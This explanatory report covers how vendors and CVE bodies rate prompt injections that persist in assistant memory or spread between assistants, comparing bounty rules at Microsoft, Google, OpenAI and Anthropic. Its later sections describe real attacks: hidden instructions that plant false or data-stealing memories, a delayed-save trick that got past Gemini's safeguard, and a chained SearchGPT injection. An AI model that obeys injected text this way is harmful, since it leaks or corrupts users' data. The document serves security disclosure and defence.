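# Rating the severity of prompt injections that persist or spread

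## What is being rated, and who gives the rating

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), such as a chatbot or AI assistant. The attacker writes text that the software treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to instruct it. If the text arrives inside something the assistant reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a document, the injection is indirect, and the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Researchers who find that an assistant is vulnerable usually report the problem to the company that makes it, and people there decide how serious it is. An ordinary injection stops working when the conversation ends. Injections are harder to rate when the assistant saves them and acts on them again weeks later, or passes them on to other people's assistants.

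### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment tool. The developer instructs an LLM to score each candidate's CV against the requirements, then adds the CV to the same prompt. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may well follow the instruction.

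The attack resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can't run as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the developer's sentence and the candidate's sentence in one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Vendors can train a model to prefer the developer's instructions, mark off the untrusted text, or scan for injection attempts. Each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability.

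David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. This shifts the focus of a rating to the model's privileges. Someone can almost certainly fool the model, so the severity of a particular finding depends more on what the fooled model can do. Where an assistant can call tools, he puts the impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Fixed checks outside the model, such as a rule that the assistant may never email strangers, can keep the real impact well below that maximum.

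### Memory, persistence and spread

An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An assistant seems to remember its user because the software around the model stores notes ("the user is vegetarian") or old conversations and adds some of them to the text the model receives later. In many assistants, the model itself triggers the saving by calling a function the vendor provides, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to trigger it too.

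Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise a page of hotel reviews, and the page contains text asking the assistant to record that she always prefers a certain chain. The model saves this note to her stored memory. Two weeks later, she starts a new conversation and asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The software loads her notes into the prompt, and the assistant recommends the chain, even though the attacker's page is not part of this conversation. The note is stored among preferences she really did express, and neither she nor the model can identify the false one unless the software recorded where each came from. This attack is called memory poisoning. A false hotel preference is a mild case, but the same mechanism can store an instruction to send her data to the attacker.

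The hotel note is persistent, meaning the injection keeps its effect after the conversation in which it arrived has ended. Spread is a separate property, in which the injection makes a compromised assistant pass it on to other users' assistants or to other agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools). For example, the text of an email could cause the recipient's assistant to copy that text into the replies it drafts, and a colleague's assistant that reads a reply could do the same. The text would keep spreading between mailboxes even though no assistant saved it to memory and each was unaffected once its conversation ended. The CV with the hidden line has neither property, because it affects only one scoring of one document. An injection can also have both, if the saved note is an instruction to copy the note into outgoing messages.

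An injection can do lasting damage without persisting. The candidate may still get the interview, and stolen data stays stolen, but in both cases the injection has finished acting. Repeated delivery is harder to classify. An email that stays in the mailbox can act again whenever an assistant opens it. Context7, a service that supplies programming documentation to AI coding agents, had a similar problem. According to its CVE record (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), attackers could plant instructions in a stored settings field, and agents received them when they made a routine request for documentation. In such cases the hostile text is still at its source, and removing it there ends the attack. A poisoned memory may keep working months after the web page that planted it is gone, so it has to be removed from each victim's account.

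### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, judged by what an attacker gains and what the attacker and the victim have to do for the attack to work. It is usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Likelihood is the chance that someone carries out the attack. Priority is how soon a particular organisation should deal with the vulnerability, given its severity, the likelihood of attack and the organisation's own circumstances.

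The most severe flaw isn't always the one attackers exploit. On 17 November 2026 the developers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, released ten security fixes, one for a critical flaw that scored 9.4, four for high-severity flaws and five for medium ones. According to Cyber Security 360's *TYPO3, la falla da 6.3 che rimette in discussione le priorità* (2026), attackers exploited only one of the ten flaws, which scored 6.3. By 30 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A customer who patched in order of score would have fixed at least five others first. The exploitation doesn't show that 6.3 was wrong, because the score measures severity and doesn't predict exploitation. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, says more generally that security teams need to consider exploitation, the exposure of their own systems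 and the business impact as well as severity.

Some public records keep these kinds of information separate. In October 2026 GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, disclosed a flaw through which a logged-in user could inject content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly have commands run in other people's names. GitLab rated it 7.3, or "high". The record also lists CISA's own labels: exploitation "none", automatable "no", and technical impact "total". The impact label describes severity, while the other two mostly relate to likelihood.

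Spread is hard to place in this scheme. An email that copies itself may do no more harm to each victim than one that doesn't, but it makes any given person far more likely to become a victim. One rater can count that as likelihood and leave the severity unchanged, while another can include the total number of people the flaw can reach in the severity.

### The people who rate it

The researcher who found the flaw usually proposes a severity in the report, often with a CVSS score, and has an obvious interest in a high one. The report then goes to a triager, who works for the vendor or for a company that runs the vendor's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for findings. The triager tries to reproduce the attack, checks it against the programme's rules on what it accepts, and makes the first decision on whether it is a valid security issue and how severe it is. Cian Heasley of the consultancy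 Acumen Cyber, quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), says that AI is producing more credible-looking reports, all of which someone has to triage.

The vendor's security team makes the final decision on severity inside the company. Bounty programmes commonly pay by severity band, so a change of one band makes a significant difference to what the researcher earns. Many vendors also use the band to set deadlines for a fix and to decide whether to publish a notice. A report that the vendor closes as invalid will normally bring no payment or notice, and the flaw will be fixed only if an engineer chooses to fix it.

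Outside the company, the main public identifier for a vulnerability is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are vendors, assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose remit fits best has the first chance to assign a number, and that is often the product's maker. GitLab, for instance, issued and scored the record of its own flaw. Amazon did the same in August for a flaw in its Strands tools for AI agents, scoring it 9.2 ("critical") on version 4.0 of CVSS and 8.1 ("high") on version 3.1. Third parties can also be CNAs. VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, issued and scored the record for a prompt injection flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source program it doesn't make.

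Before assigning a CVE number, a CNA has to decide that a vulnerability exists, and prompt injection fits the rules for this badly. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by the violation of a security policy, which may be implicit. Writing into a user's memory without her consent seems to meet that definition. But the rules also advise CNAs not to count the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. A vendor could argue that training a model to ignore injected instructions is such a technique. This argument works fairly well against a report that shows only a model following a stranger's instructions, but it is much weaker if the report shows the injected text altering stored data. CNAs that cannot reach a clear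 decision should err towards assigning a number.

A memory-poisoning report may contain more than one vulnerability. Flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get separate CVE numbers. For example, a vendor could require the user's confirmation before every save without making the model any less susceptible to injected instructions. But conditions that depend on one another to cause a vulnerability count as one, and a CNA in doubt about whether two issues are independently fixable should issue a single number. The score may therefore apply to the whole attack chain or only one flaw in it, and the two can deserve quite different ratings.

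### What the National Vulnerability Database still scores

For years the closest thing to a routine second opinion was the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Its analysts aimed to add details to every CVE record, and they gave each one their own severity score even if the CNA had already supplied one. NIST ended both practices on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog dating from early 2024 kept them behind.

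The database still lists every CVE, but the analysts now give priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a presidential order, EO 14028 (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). The rest go into a lowest-priority category with no date for analysis. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one, though anyone can request a NIST score by email.

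A memory-poisoning flaw in a consumer chatbot will probably fall outside all three groups unless CISA learns of real attacks. A flaw in an assistant that federal agencies use is more likely to fall inside one. In either case, the CNA's score will normally stand unchecked, and if the CNA is the vendor, the public score is the vendor's own. There may also be no score, because the CVE Program doesn't require a record to include severity. The arrangement could change again. The agency invited comments until 13 October 2026 on modernising the database, and one question, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), was whether present severity scoring is sufficient for an AI-driven environment.

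A company that runs the affected software itself can read the record, judge its exposure and decide when to install the fix. A company that rents an assistant running on the vendor's servers has no fix to install. It can switch memory off, limit which documents and mailboxes the assistant may read, or stop using it, but only if it hears about the problem.

### Flaws that never get a number

Flaws in these hosted assistants often get no CVE number. By mid-October 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed 19 CVE records under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the weakness type for prompt injection. This undercounts prompt injection flaws, since a CNA can file one under another type, but 19 is still very few compared with the more than 67,000 CVEs of all kinds that the program had published in 2026 by 18 September (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The first four records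 listed all concern software with numbered versions, where users need to know which version they are running.

A CNA may not refuse a CVE number solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI, and there is a tag for records whose products exist only as hosted services. The CVE Program recommends disclosing a flaw and assigning it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act on it or assess their risk. When a vendor repairs its own servers, customers usually have nothing to do, so the decision usually depends on whether the flaw could cause significant harm, which the vendor judges. If its team has rated the report low, it has already judged that the flaw couldn't. If the vendor then doesn't intend to publish the flaw and expects nobody else to, the rules forbid it to assign a number. A low private rating can therefore prevent anyone outside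 the vendor from ever rating the flaw.

Because the injection persists, the researcher has an argument here that wouldn't apply to an ordinary one. Repairing the server stops new poisoned notes, but those already saved stay in users' accounts until somebody deletes them. Unless the vendor can find and remove them, users have to check their own saved notes, so the fix requires action by parties other than the vendor.

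A researcher can challenge a vendor's refusal to assign a number. If the finding is still private and the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the researcher can use the program's dispute procedure. If the finding is already public and the vendor declines to assign a number, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program must make its own judgement and, if it finds a vulnerability, get another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as a CNA of last resort, also accepts requests directly from the discoverer when the vendor is unwilling or cannot be reached, provided the claim is unique and valid. Researchers therefore have stronger recourse once a finding is public, which is a problem for anyone who has agreed to a bounty programme's confidentiality terms. The August 2026 rules partly address this by removing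 a CNA's right to go first if it offers no way to request a number without terms that would block the number's assignment or publication.

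## Checking whether the vendor's rules admit the report

Triagers check a report against the bounty programme's scope rules before they rate its severity, and researchers can read the same rules before writing the report. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish their rules, which treat prompt injection quite differently. Only Google lists persistence, and none of the four appears to list spread.

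The rules are easier to compare with some concrete findings. Each of these is an indirect injection.

- The hotel note is the false preference that a web page planted in a user's memory in the previous section. No data leaves her account.
- The data-stealing note arrives in the same way, but it is an instruction to send details of her later conversations to the attacker. After the save, she only has to go on using the assistant.
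- The self-copying email, also from the previous section, spreads through the replies that assistants draft. It steals nothing and saves nothing to memory.

### Content issues and security issues

All four companies separate the content a model produces from the security of the product around it, and their bounties mainly cover security. The standard example of a content issue is a jailbreak, in which a user words a prompt so that the model gives an answer its maker trained it to refuse. An injection that someone types into their own chat is much the same, because it attacks only their own session.

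Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives the fullest explanation of why a bounty programme would exclude jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so their harm is hard to assess. Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same bug is also hard, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

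The last two reasons apply almost as well to indirect prompt injection. Many different wordings could plant the same hotel note, and David C argued that nobody may ever completely fix the underlying weakness. A vendor that relied on those reasons alone would have to exclude indirect injection too. Indirect injection differs because its victim isn't the attacker. A memory-poisoning report therefore has to show where the text came from. If the researcher only types "remember that I prefer this hotel" into their own chat, the triager will see a user changing their own settings.

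A report may be rejected even if the attack has a victim, because the attack may only change what the assistant tells her. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of another bounty programme for AI models and applications, classifies an attack by whether the attacker can read, write or execute something through the application. It treats an attack that affects only the model's output as a problem with the model. The hotel note is hard to classify this way because the assistant writes to stored data when it saves the note, but the only effect the victim could notice is a biased answer. A triager could call it a security issue because of the write or a content issue because of the answer. Many disagreements over memory poisoning are about which of these should decide the classification.

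A false fact in memory can also do much more than bias an answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes a case in which attackers altered a procurement agent's memory so that it acted as though it had authority to approve purchases of up to $500,000. A researcher who can write false facts into memory should therefore find the most consequential decision the assistant bases on its memory and show that a false fact can change it.

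### Microsoft

Microsoft publishes a *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a table that its security team uses as a guideline for triage. According to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025), the company uses this table and a similar one for online services to rate the severity of reports on Copilot, its AI assistant.

Under the table's November 2024 wording, a prompt injection's rating depends on what the attacker gains. If the attacker can steal another user's data or perform "privileged actions" on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important when the victim has to act, for example by clicking. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the finding as a "content-related issue", which it assesses separately under its responsible AI principles and gives no severity.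 Triagers also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

These rules clearly admit the data-stealing note, but it could be rated Critical or Important. The victim asked the assistant to summarise a page, and Microsoft's examples, "zero click" for Critical and "one or more clicks" for Important, leave it unclear whether an ordinary request to the assistant counts as interaction. A researcher could argue that summarising pages is what the product is for. A triager could reply that the attack fails against anyone who never asks about that page. Once the assistant has saved the note, the theft continues without any further mistake by the victim, but she still had to take the first step. Important seems the safer claim, unless the text can arrive in something the assistant processes by itself, such as incoming email.

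The hotel note's rating depends on whether saving a memory is a privileged action, a term the table doesn't define. If it is, the note is Important; otherwise the note only influences output and has no severity. The table has no lower grade for prompt injection, so a triager who thinks Important is excessive can only choose the other listed outcome, treating the report as a content issue. That outcome doesn't suit a real but fairly mild finding.

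The table's categories also don't fit persistence well. Prompt injection falls under inference manipulation, which covers attacks on the model's response to "individual inference requests", meaning single calls to the model, but a saved note affects many later calls. The table's poisoning entries cover tampering with a model during training, for example by altering its training data. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), whose guide to triaging AI flaws Microsoft still had online in March 2026, also define data poisoning as corrupting the training data. Memory poisoning alters the text that the software adds to the model's prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

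The definition rules out applying the poisoning entry to the hotel note. If a triager applied it by analogy, the note would be Critical, because the entry requires only that the poisoned model's content goes directly to people other than the attacker. There's a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since a poisoned model may serve many people and a poisoned memory normally serves one. But Microsoft already accepts that a lasting change to a model can deserve the top rating even when the attacker steals nothing, so a researcher could fairly ask why a lasting change to one user's assistant should have no severity.

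Researchers should be careful about citing Microsoft's older explanations, because the company has since narrowed its test. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from 2023, treats an injected prompt as a vulnerability only if it substantially changes the model's behaviour. Irrelevant information doesn't qualify, but an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task does. The hotel page would probably qualify, since the user asked for a summary and the assistant also edited her memory. Microsoft then also gave higher severity to a manipulated response shown directly to other users, which would cover the biased recommendation. By November 2024, its table required data theft or a privileged action.

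Microsoft's general categories may offer another route, since they still apply to its AI products. Its 2023 explanation classed direct modification of a model's stored weights as tampering. A researcher could argue that saved memories are user data held by an online service, and that changing them without permission is also tampering. The weakness is that Microsoft's example involved someone altering the stored files directly, while a memory-poisoning attacker persuades the model to use a save function that works as designed. Microsoft's explanations don't settle whether that counts as tampering.

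Microsoft mentions neither persistence nor spread in the AI table, although its general severity ratings for software include network worms. The self-copying email would be rated Important if placing text in a user's outgoing mail counts as a privileged action, and Critical if the assistant also sends the replies without asking. A triager who regards a draft as only output could treat the email as a content issue. In each case, the rating would be the same whether the email could reach one colleague or an entire company.

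On its consumer Copilot bounty page in May 2026, Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for Critical inference manipulation, $4,000 for Important, $1,000 for Moderate and nothing for Low. The bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, had the same top two amounts but paid nothing for Moderate. If a triager rated the hotel note Moderate as a compromise, the researcher would receive at most $1,000 for one product and nothing for the other. Microsoft also says in its table for online services that it always prioritises fixing Critical and Important issues, but it makes no such promise for lower ratings.

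### Google

Google has changed its rules on prompt injection, but the older ones are useful for comparison. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* put a prompt injection in scope if it was invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets. The hotel note fits this description quite well if the assistant's memory counts as part of the account. But if the assistant displays a notice whenever it saves something, a triager could say that the victim had a chance to see the attack.

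Google set rewards under those rules with a grid of impact against probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability included what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to discover the attack. Rewards ranged from a credit in Google's hall of fame when both were low to $13,337 when both were high. An attack with low impact and high probability earned $1,337.

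This grid could account for some of what makes persistent injections worse. A hidden note that the victim would probably never find would score higher on probability. The size of the user base is less useful for rating spread, because an ordinary injection that the attacker has to deliver by hand may put the same users at risk. An injection that copies itself might still raise the probability that any one user is affected.

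In October 2025 Google started a separate reward programme for AI products. According to SecurityWeek, its scope includes attacks that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or lead to "the persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment". The last category closely matches memory poisoning, and a researcher can use it without showing that the attacker stole anything. Google still excludes content issues. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it says a reward programme isn't "the right format" for them and asks users to report them from inside the product, with details of the model and the context.

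The rewards show how seriously Google takes each kind of attack. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives these upper limits, before any bonus for quality or novelty:

| Category | Top reward |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 |
| Context manipulation | $5,000 |

Google pays its highest base award for reports on its flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. Its context manipulation category seems to cover lasting changes to a victim's AI environment. If so, Google accepts reports of persistent injections because they persist, but pays at most a quarter of what it pays for a severe rogue action. The same cap applies to enabling phishing.

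The hotel note could arguably fit more than one category, because it also modifies the victim's data, and the choice could multiply the maximum reward by four. But Google has a specific category for persistent manipulation, so a triager would probably put a note that only biases recommendations there and reserve the rogue actions category for notes that make the assistant do something, such as delete files or send messages. The data-stealing note is easier to classify, since exfiltration fits the harm better than context manipulation and has a higher limit. The published amounts don't appear to include extra payment for theft that continues for months.

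The self-copying email has no obvious category. It might count as a rogue action, because the assistant inserts an attacker's text into mail sent in the victim's name. The programme accepts persistent injection of HTML code that affects other users, but only on Google-branded sites and only if it makes phishing convincing. This rule is about web pages, so it wouldn't cover an email passing between assistants.

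### OpenAI and Bugcrowd's ratings

OpenAI runs two public bounties on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programmes. The security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. OpenAI launched the safety bounty on 25 March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may move a report between the two programmes, so the safety bounty may still accept a memory-poisoning report that fails under the security rules.

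OpenAI's security bounty excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have an additional "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. Its reason is that model safety problems are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly. The data-stealing note meets this condition if the researcher can show test data arriving at a server they control. The hotel note is less certain to meet it. The researcher can easily verify the changed memory by opening the list of saved notes, but a triager could accept that the memory changed and still deny that the change is a security impact. It would help to point out that the fix can be specific, such as a confirmation step before each save, so OpenAI's reason for the exclusion doesn't really apply.

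For most reports that pass, the first severity rating comes from Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, which assigns types of vulnerability a priority from P1, the most serious, to P5, which is informational. OpenAI reserves the right to change the priority because of likelihood or impact, and promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. It pays nothing for P5 reports. Because the type of vulnerability sets the starting priority, the same poisoned memory might start at quite different priorities depending on whether the triager classifies it as a data leak or an unwanted model response.

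A prompt injection report can receive the top severity rating, P1. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reported that prompt injection leaked other people's health and personal data from ChatGPT, and Bugcrowd lists the report as P1 and resolved, with a $2,000 reward. The description of the leak is Uzonyi's own and includes complaints about how triagers handled the report, so it isn't independent evidence of what happened. The reward was 2% of the programme's maximum, so a P1 rating doesn't guarantee a large payment.

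The safety bounty is more explicit about injection. It covers third-party text that can hijack a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the Codex coding agent, Operator, Connectors and other ChatGPT tools among the products covered, and reports a top reward of $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues reported with clear recommended fixes.

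OpenAI's 50% threshold is unclear for an attack with two stages. Suppose the malicious page gets its note saved in 60% of attempts, and a saved note takes effect in 60% of later conversations. Each stage passes, but the chance that a single attempt leads to a leak in the next conversation is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which fails. If an attempt counts as successful when the note takes effect at least once in three later conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 56%, which passes. OpenAI doesn't specify which count applies, so a report should give the success rate for each stage and the number of later conversations tested. Counting several conversations seems fairer, because the victim of a persistent injection is exposed to it every time she uses the assistant.

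The data-stealing note falls within the safety bounty if it meets this threshold and involves one of the agentic products. The hotel note probably isn't a harmful action by OpenAI's definition, but it might qualify under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report relying on this clause would be stronger if it proposed a fix as well as describing the harm.

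The relevant rules for the self-copying email are those on connectors, which let an agent reach other services such as mailboxes. Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software. According to DIGIT, OpenAI wants reports of flaws in MCP connections that lead to unauthorised data access or to actions under someone else's account. Copying a stranger's text into a victim's mail may qualify as such an action. But OpenAI mentions neither persistence nor spread, and its 50% threshold for third-party prompt injection is the same whether or not the text copies itself.

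### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply, because its bounty policy of 7 May 2026 doesn't mention prompt injection. The policy covers only vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly covers technical flaws such as SQL injection, misconfiguration and privilege escalation, and excludes adversarial testing of models and content issues with prompts and responses.

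Anthropic's separate bounty for its models, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for universal jailbreaks against the classifiers that screen those models for dangerous content. A universal jailbreak is a technique that reliably obtains forbidden answers to any question. A poisoned memory is not a jailbreak, so this program wouldn't help here. Anthropic invites people to email it about other safety concerns with its models, but doesn't promise payment for them in its policy.

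A report to Anthropic therefore needs to identify a failure in code. Anthropic's policy gives a possible example: flaws that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, which normally asks the user before running a command. Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for these flaws. It still welcomes reports of them but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. An injection that gets past the permission prompt is thus a recognised kind of vulnerability, even though the attack begins with a model following the wrong text. By the same reasoning, the data-stealing note should be admissible if it gets data out past a check meant to stop it.

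If there was no such check, it is less clear whether the rules admit the report. The researcher can argue that the missing check is the flaw, while Anthropic can argue that obeying the text was model behaviour. The case for the hotel note is weaker still, because the save function worked as its developers intended.

Coding agents often keep their standing instructions in files inside the project folder, so an injection can persist by writing hostile instructions there. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and Anthropic says that the user who turns it on is responsible for the results, even if other software then executes those files. Anthropic could therefore object to a report of an injection that relies on this mode. The report would be stronger if the attack also worked in the default mode.

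The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid bounties for prompt injections that hijacked AI agents, and then said little in public about the flaws. The cases it discusses involve conventional security damage, such as the theft of a GitHub token, a credential that gives access to a developer's code. They suggest that the exclusion of model content doesn't rule out injections that cause such damage, but they don't show how Anthropic would treat an injection that only changes memory.

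### Rules on testing and disclosure

A finding within scope can still become ineligible because of how the researcher demonstrated it. Google's older rules limited researchers to targeting their own accounts. OpenAI lets them interact only with their own accounts unless it authorises more, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise the security of anyone else's. These rules are easy enough to follow when testing memory poisoning, because the researcher can publish the page containing the injection from one of their accounts and play the victim with another.

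The self-copying email is more difficult, since a convincing demonstration could spread to people who never agreed to take part. A researcher can send it between mailboxes they own, with no outside addresses in the thread, and show that the text arrives intact in the next reply. This proves that the email can copy itself but not how far it would spread, and Anthropic's rule against exploiting a flaw beyond what is minimally required to prove it seems to forbid testing that.

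Anthropic's policy asks for one vulnerability per report but allows several if the researcher has to chain them to demonstrate impact. A report on a persistent injection can therefore include both the save and the later theft. It should include both, because a triager who receives the save alone may see only the hotel note. Splitting them wouldn't necessarily earn more, since Anthropic pays once for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause.

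A vendor's disclosure terms determine what a researcher can do if the vendor rejects the report. OpenAI's security programme requires researchers to keep findings confidential until its security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal anything about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. Google makes payment conditional on reasonable notice and time to fix the problem, and otherwise doesn't try to control publication. Terms like OpenAI's and Anthropic's can therefore delay a researcher's use of the stronger CVE remedies described earlier.

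### The same findings under each set of rules

The table applies the vendors' published rules to the three findings. None of the vendors has published a decision on these exact cases, so most of the entries are judgements about how a triager could reasonably read the rules. Dollar amounts are the most Google would pay before bonuses.

| Rules | Hotel note | Data-stealing note | Self-copying email | Persistence or spread named? |
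|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, AI severity table | Content issue; Important if saving a memory is a privileged action | Important; Critical if the victim does nothing | Important if adding text to outgoing mail is a privileged action, and Critical if the assistant also sends it unasked; otherwise a content issue | Neither |
| Google, AI reward programme | In scope, probably as context manipulation (up to $5,000) | In scope as data exfiltration (up to $15,000) | Possibly a rogue action (up to $20,000) | Persistence |
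| OpenAI, security bounty | Out, unless the changed memory counts as a security impact | In scope if the researcher can verify the theft | Out, unless the researcher can verify a security impact | Neither |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Case by case | In scope if it works at least half the time on a covered product | In scope if copying the text is a harmful action and works at least half the time | Neither |
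| Anthropic, bounty policy | Probably out, as model behaviour | In scope if it defeats a check in the code; otherwise unclear | Unclear; stronger if mail leaves without a required approval | Neither |

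## Why memory poisoning has been rated low

The vendors' rules leave triagers a lot of discretion over a finding like the hotel note, so the triagers' decisions on real reports are a better guide. Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from the researchers, who describe what they demonstrated and quote the vendor's answer. This record is incomplete because researchers have more reason to publish when they disagree with the answer, and the reasons vendors publish are short.

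### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT's memory feature in beta in February 2024 (Al-Sibai, *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*). By May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported that text from other people could be used to add memories to it. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes tests in which he hid instructions in a Google document that the user mentions in a chat, in an uploaded image and in a web page. The document and the image worked. Each line of the attacker's list of false facts became a separate memory, and ChatGPT used them in a new conversation. Rehberger could plant dozens at once and could also make ChatGPT delete every memory the user had.

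The attack through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the page but at first refused to save any memories, and Rehberger got past the refusal only a few times. He concluded that OpenAI was relying on the model to resist and had no fixed rule against saving memories once untrusted text had entered the chat.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". Rehberger objected that it was a security vulnerability, because the attack alters data stored in the user's profile and affects all her later conversations. But OpenAI's decision was fairly predictable. OpenAI already excluded prompt and response content, as TechTarget had reported, and a triager could classify Rehberger's examples, false facts and altered answers, as content. OpenAI also told researchers in 2024 that model safety issues often need "substantial research and a broader approach".

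In June he sent a second report, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction to send the user's data to the attacker. It used a method he had first reported in April 2023, in which an injection makes ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server and put the data in the image's web address. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version, and the macOS app shipped without effective protection. Once the memory was in place, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply in each new conversation.

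OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app closed the image channel, but websites and documents could still write anything to memory.

These two reports are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The researcher, the product and the memory flaw were the same, and OpenAI acted only on the report that included data theft. But OpenAI had started closing the image channel before ChatGPT had a memory feature, so Rehberger could probably have got the macOS leak accepted without mentioning memory. OpenAI took the leak seriously, but it may never have changed its mind about the memory writes.

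### Google's low rating for Gemini

Google did rate a memory write. Its assistant Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, such as the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted text. Rehberger got around this by delaying the save, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. A hidden instruction in a document told Gemini to save certain facts if the user's next message was an ordinary word such as "yes" or "no". When the user answered a harmless question at the end of its summary of the document, Gemini treated the save as her own request and recorded that she was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

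Rehberger reported this memory-poisoning attack to Google in December 2024. Google assessed it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, though only the impact rating is a judgement of severity. Under Google's abuse rules, a report with those ratings earned no reward, but the product team could still fix the problem. Rehberger conceded that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that they could still cause significant harm to a particular user.

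Google responded differently when an attacker could read Gemini's memory instead of writing to it. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security company Tenable, describes an injection that made Gemini send the user's saved information and location to an attacker's server through its browsing tool. Google changed the product to prevent this. The contrast is only suggestive because the two attacks use different flaws, but it resembles the one at OpenAI.

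### Tenable's ChatGPT reports

Tenable also attacked ChatGPT's memory, despite a sensible safeguard. When ChatGPT opened a web page, a second model, SearchGPT, read it. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so a hostile page could directly fool only a model with no private data to leak. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) describes how an injection, which could be in the comments under an ordinary blog post, got SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer. ChatGPT read that answer as part of its own conversation and obeyed, even when the instruction was to save a memory. The saved memory was an instruction to leak private information with every response.

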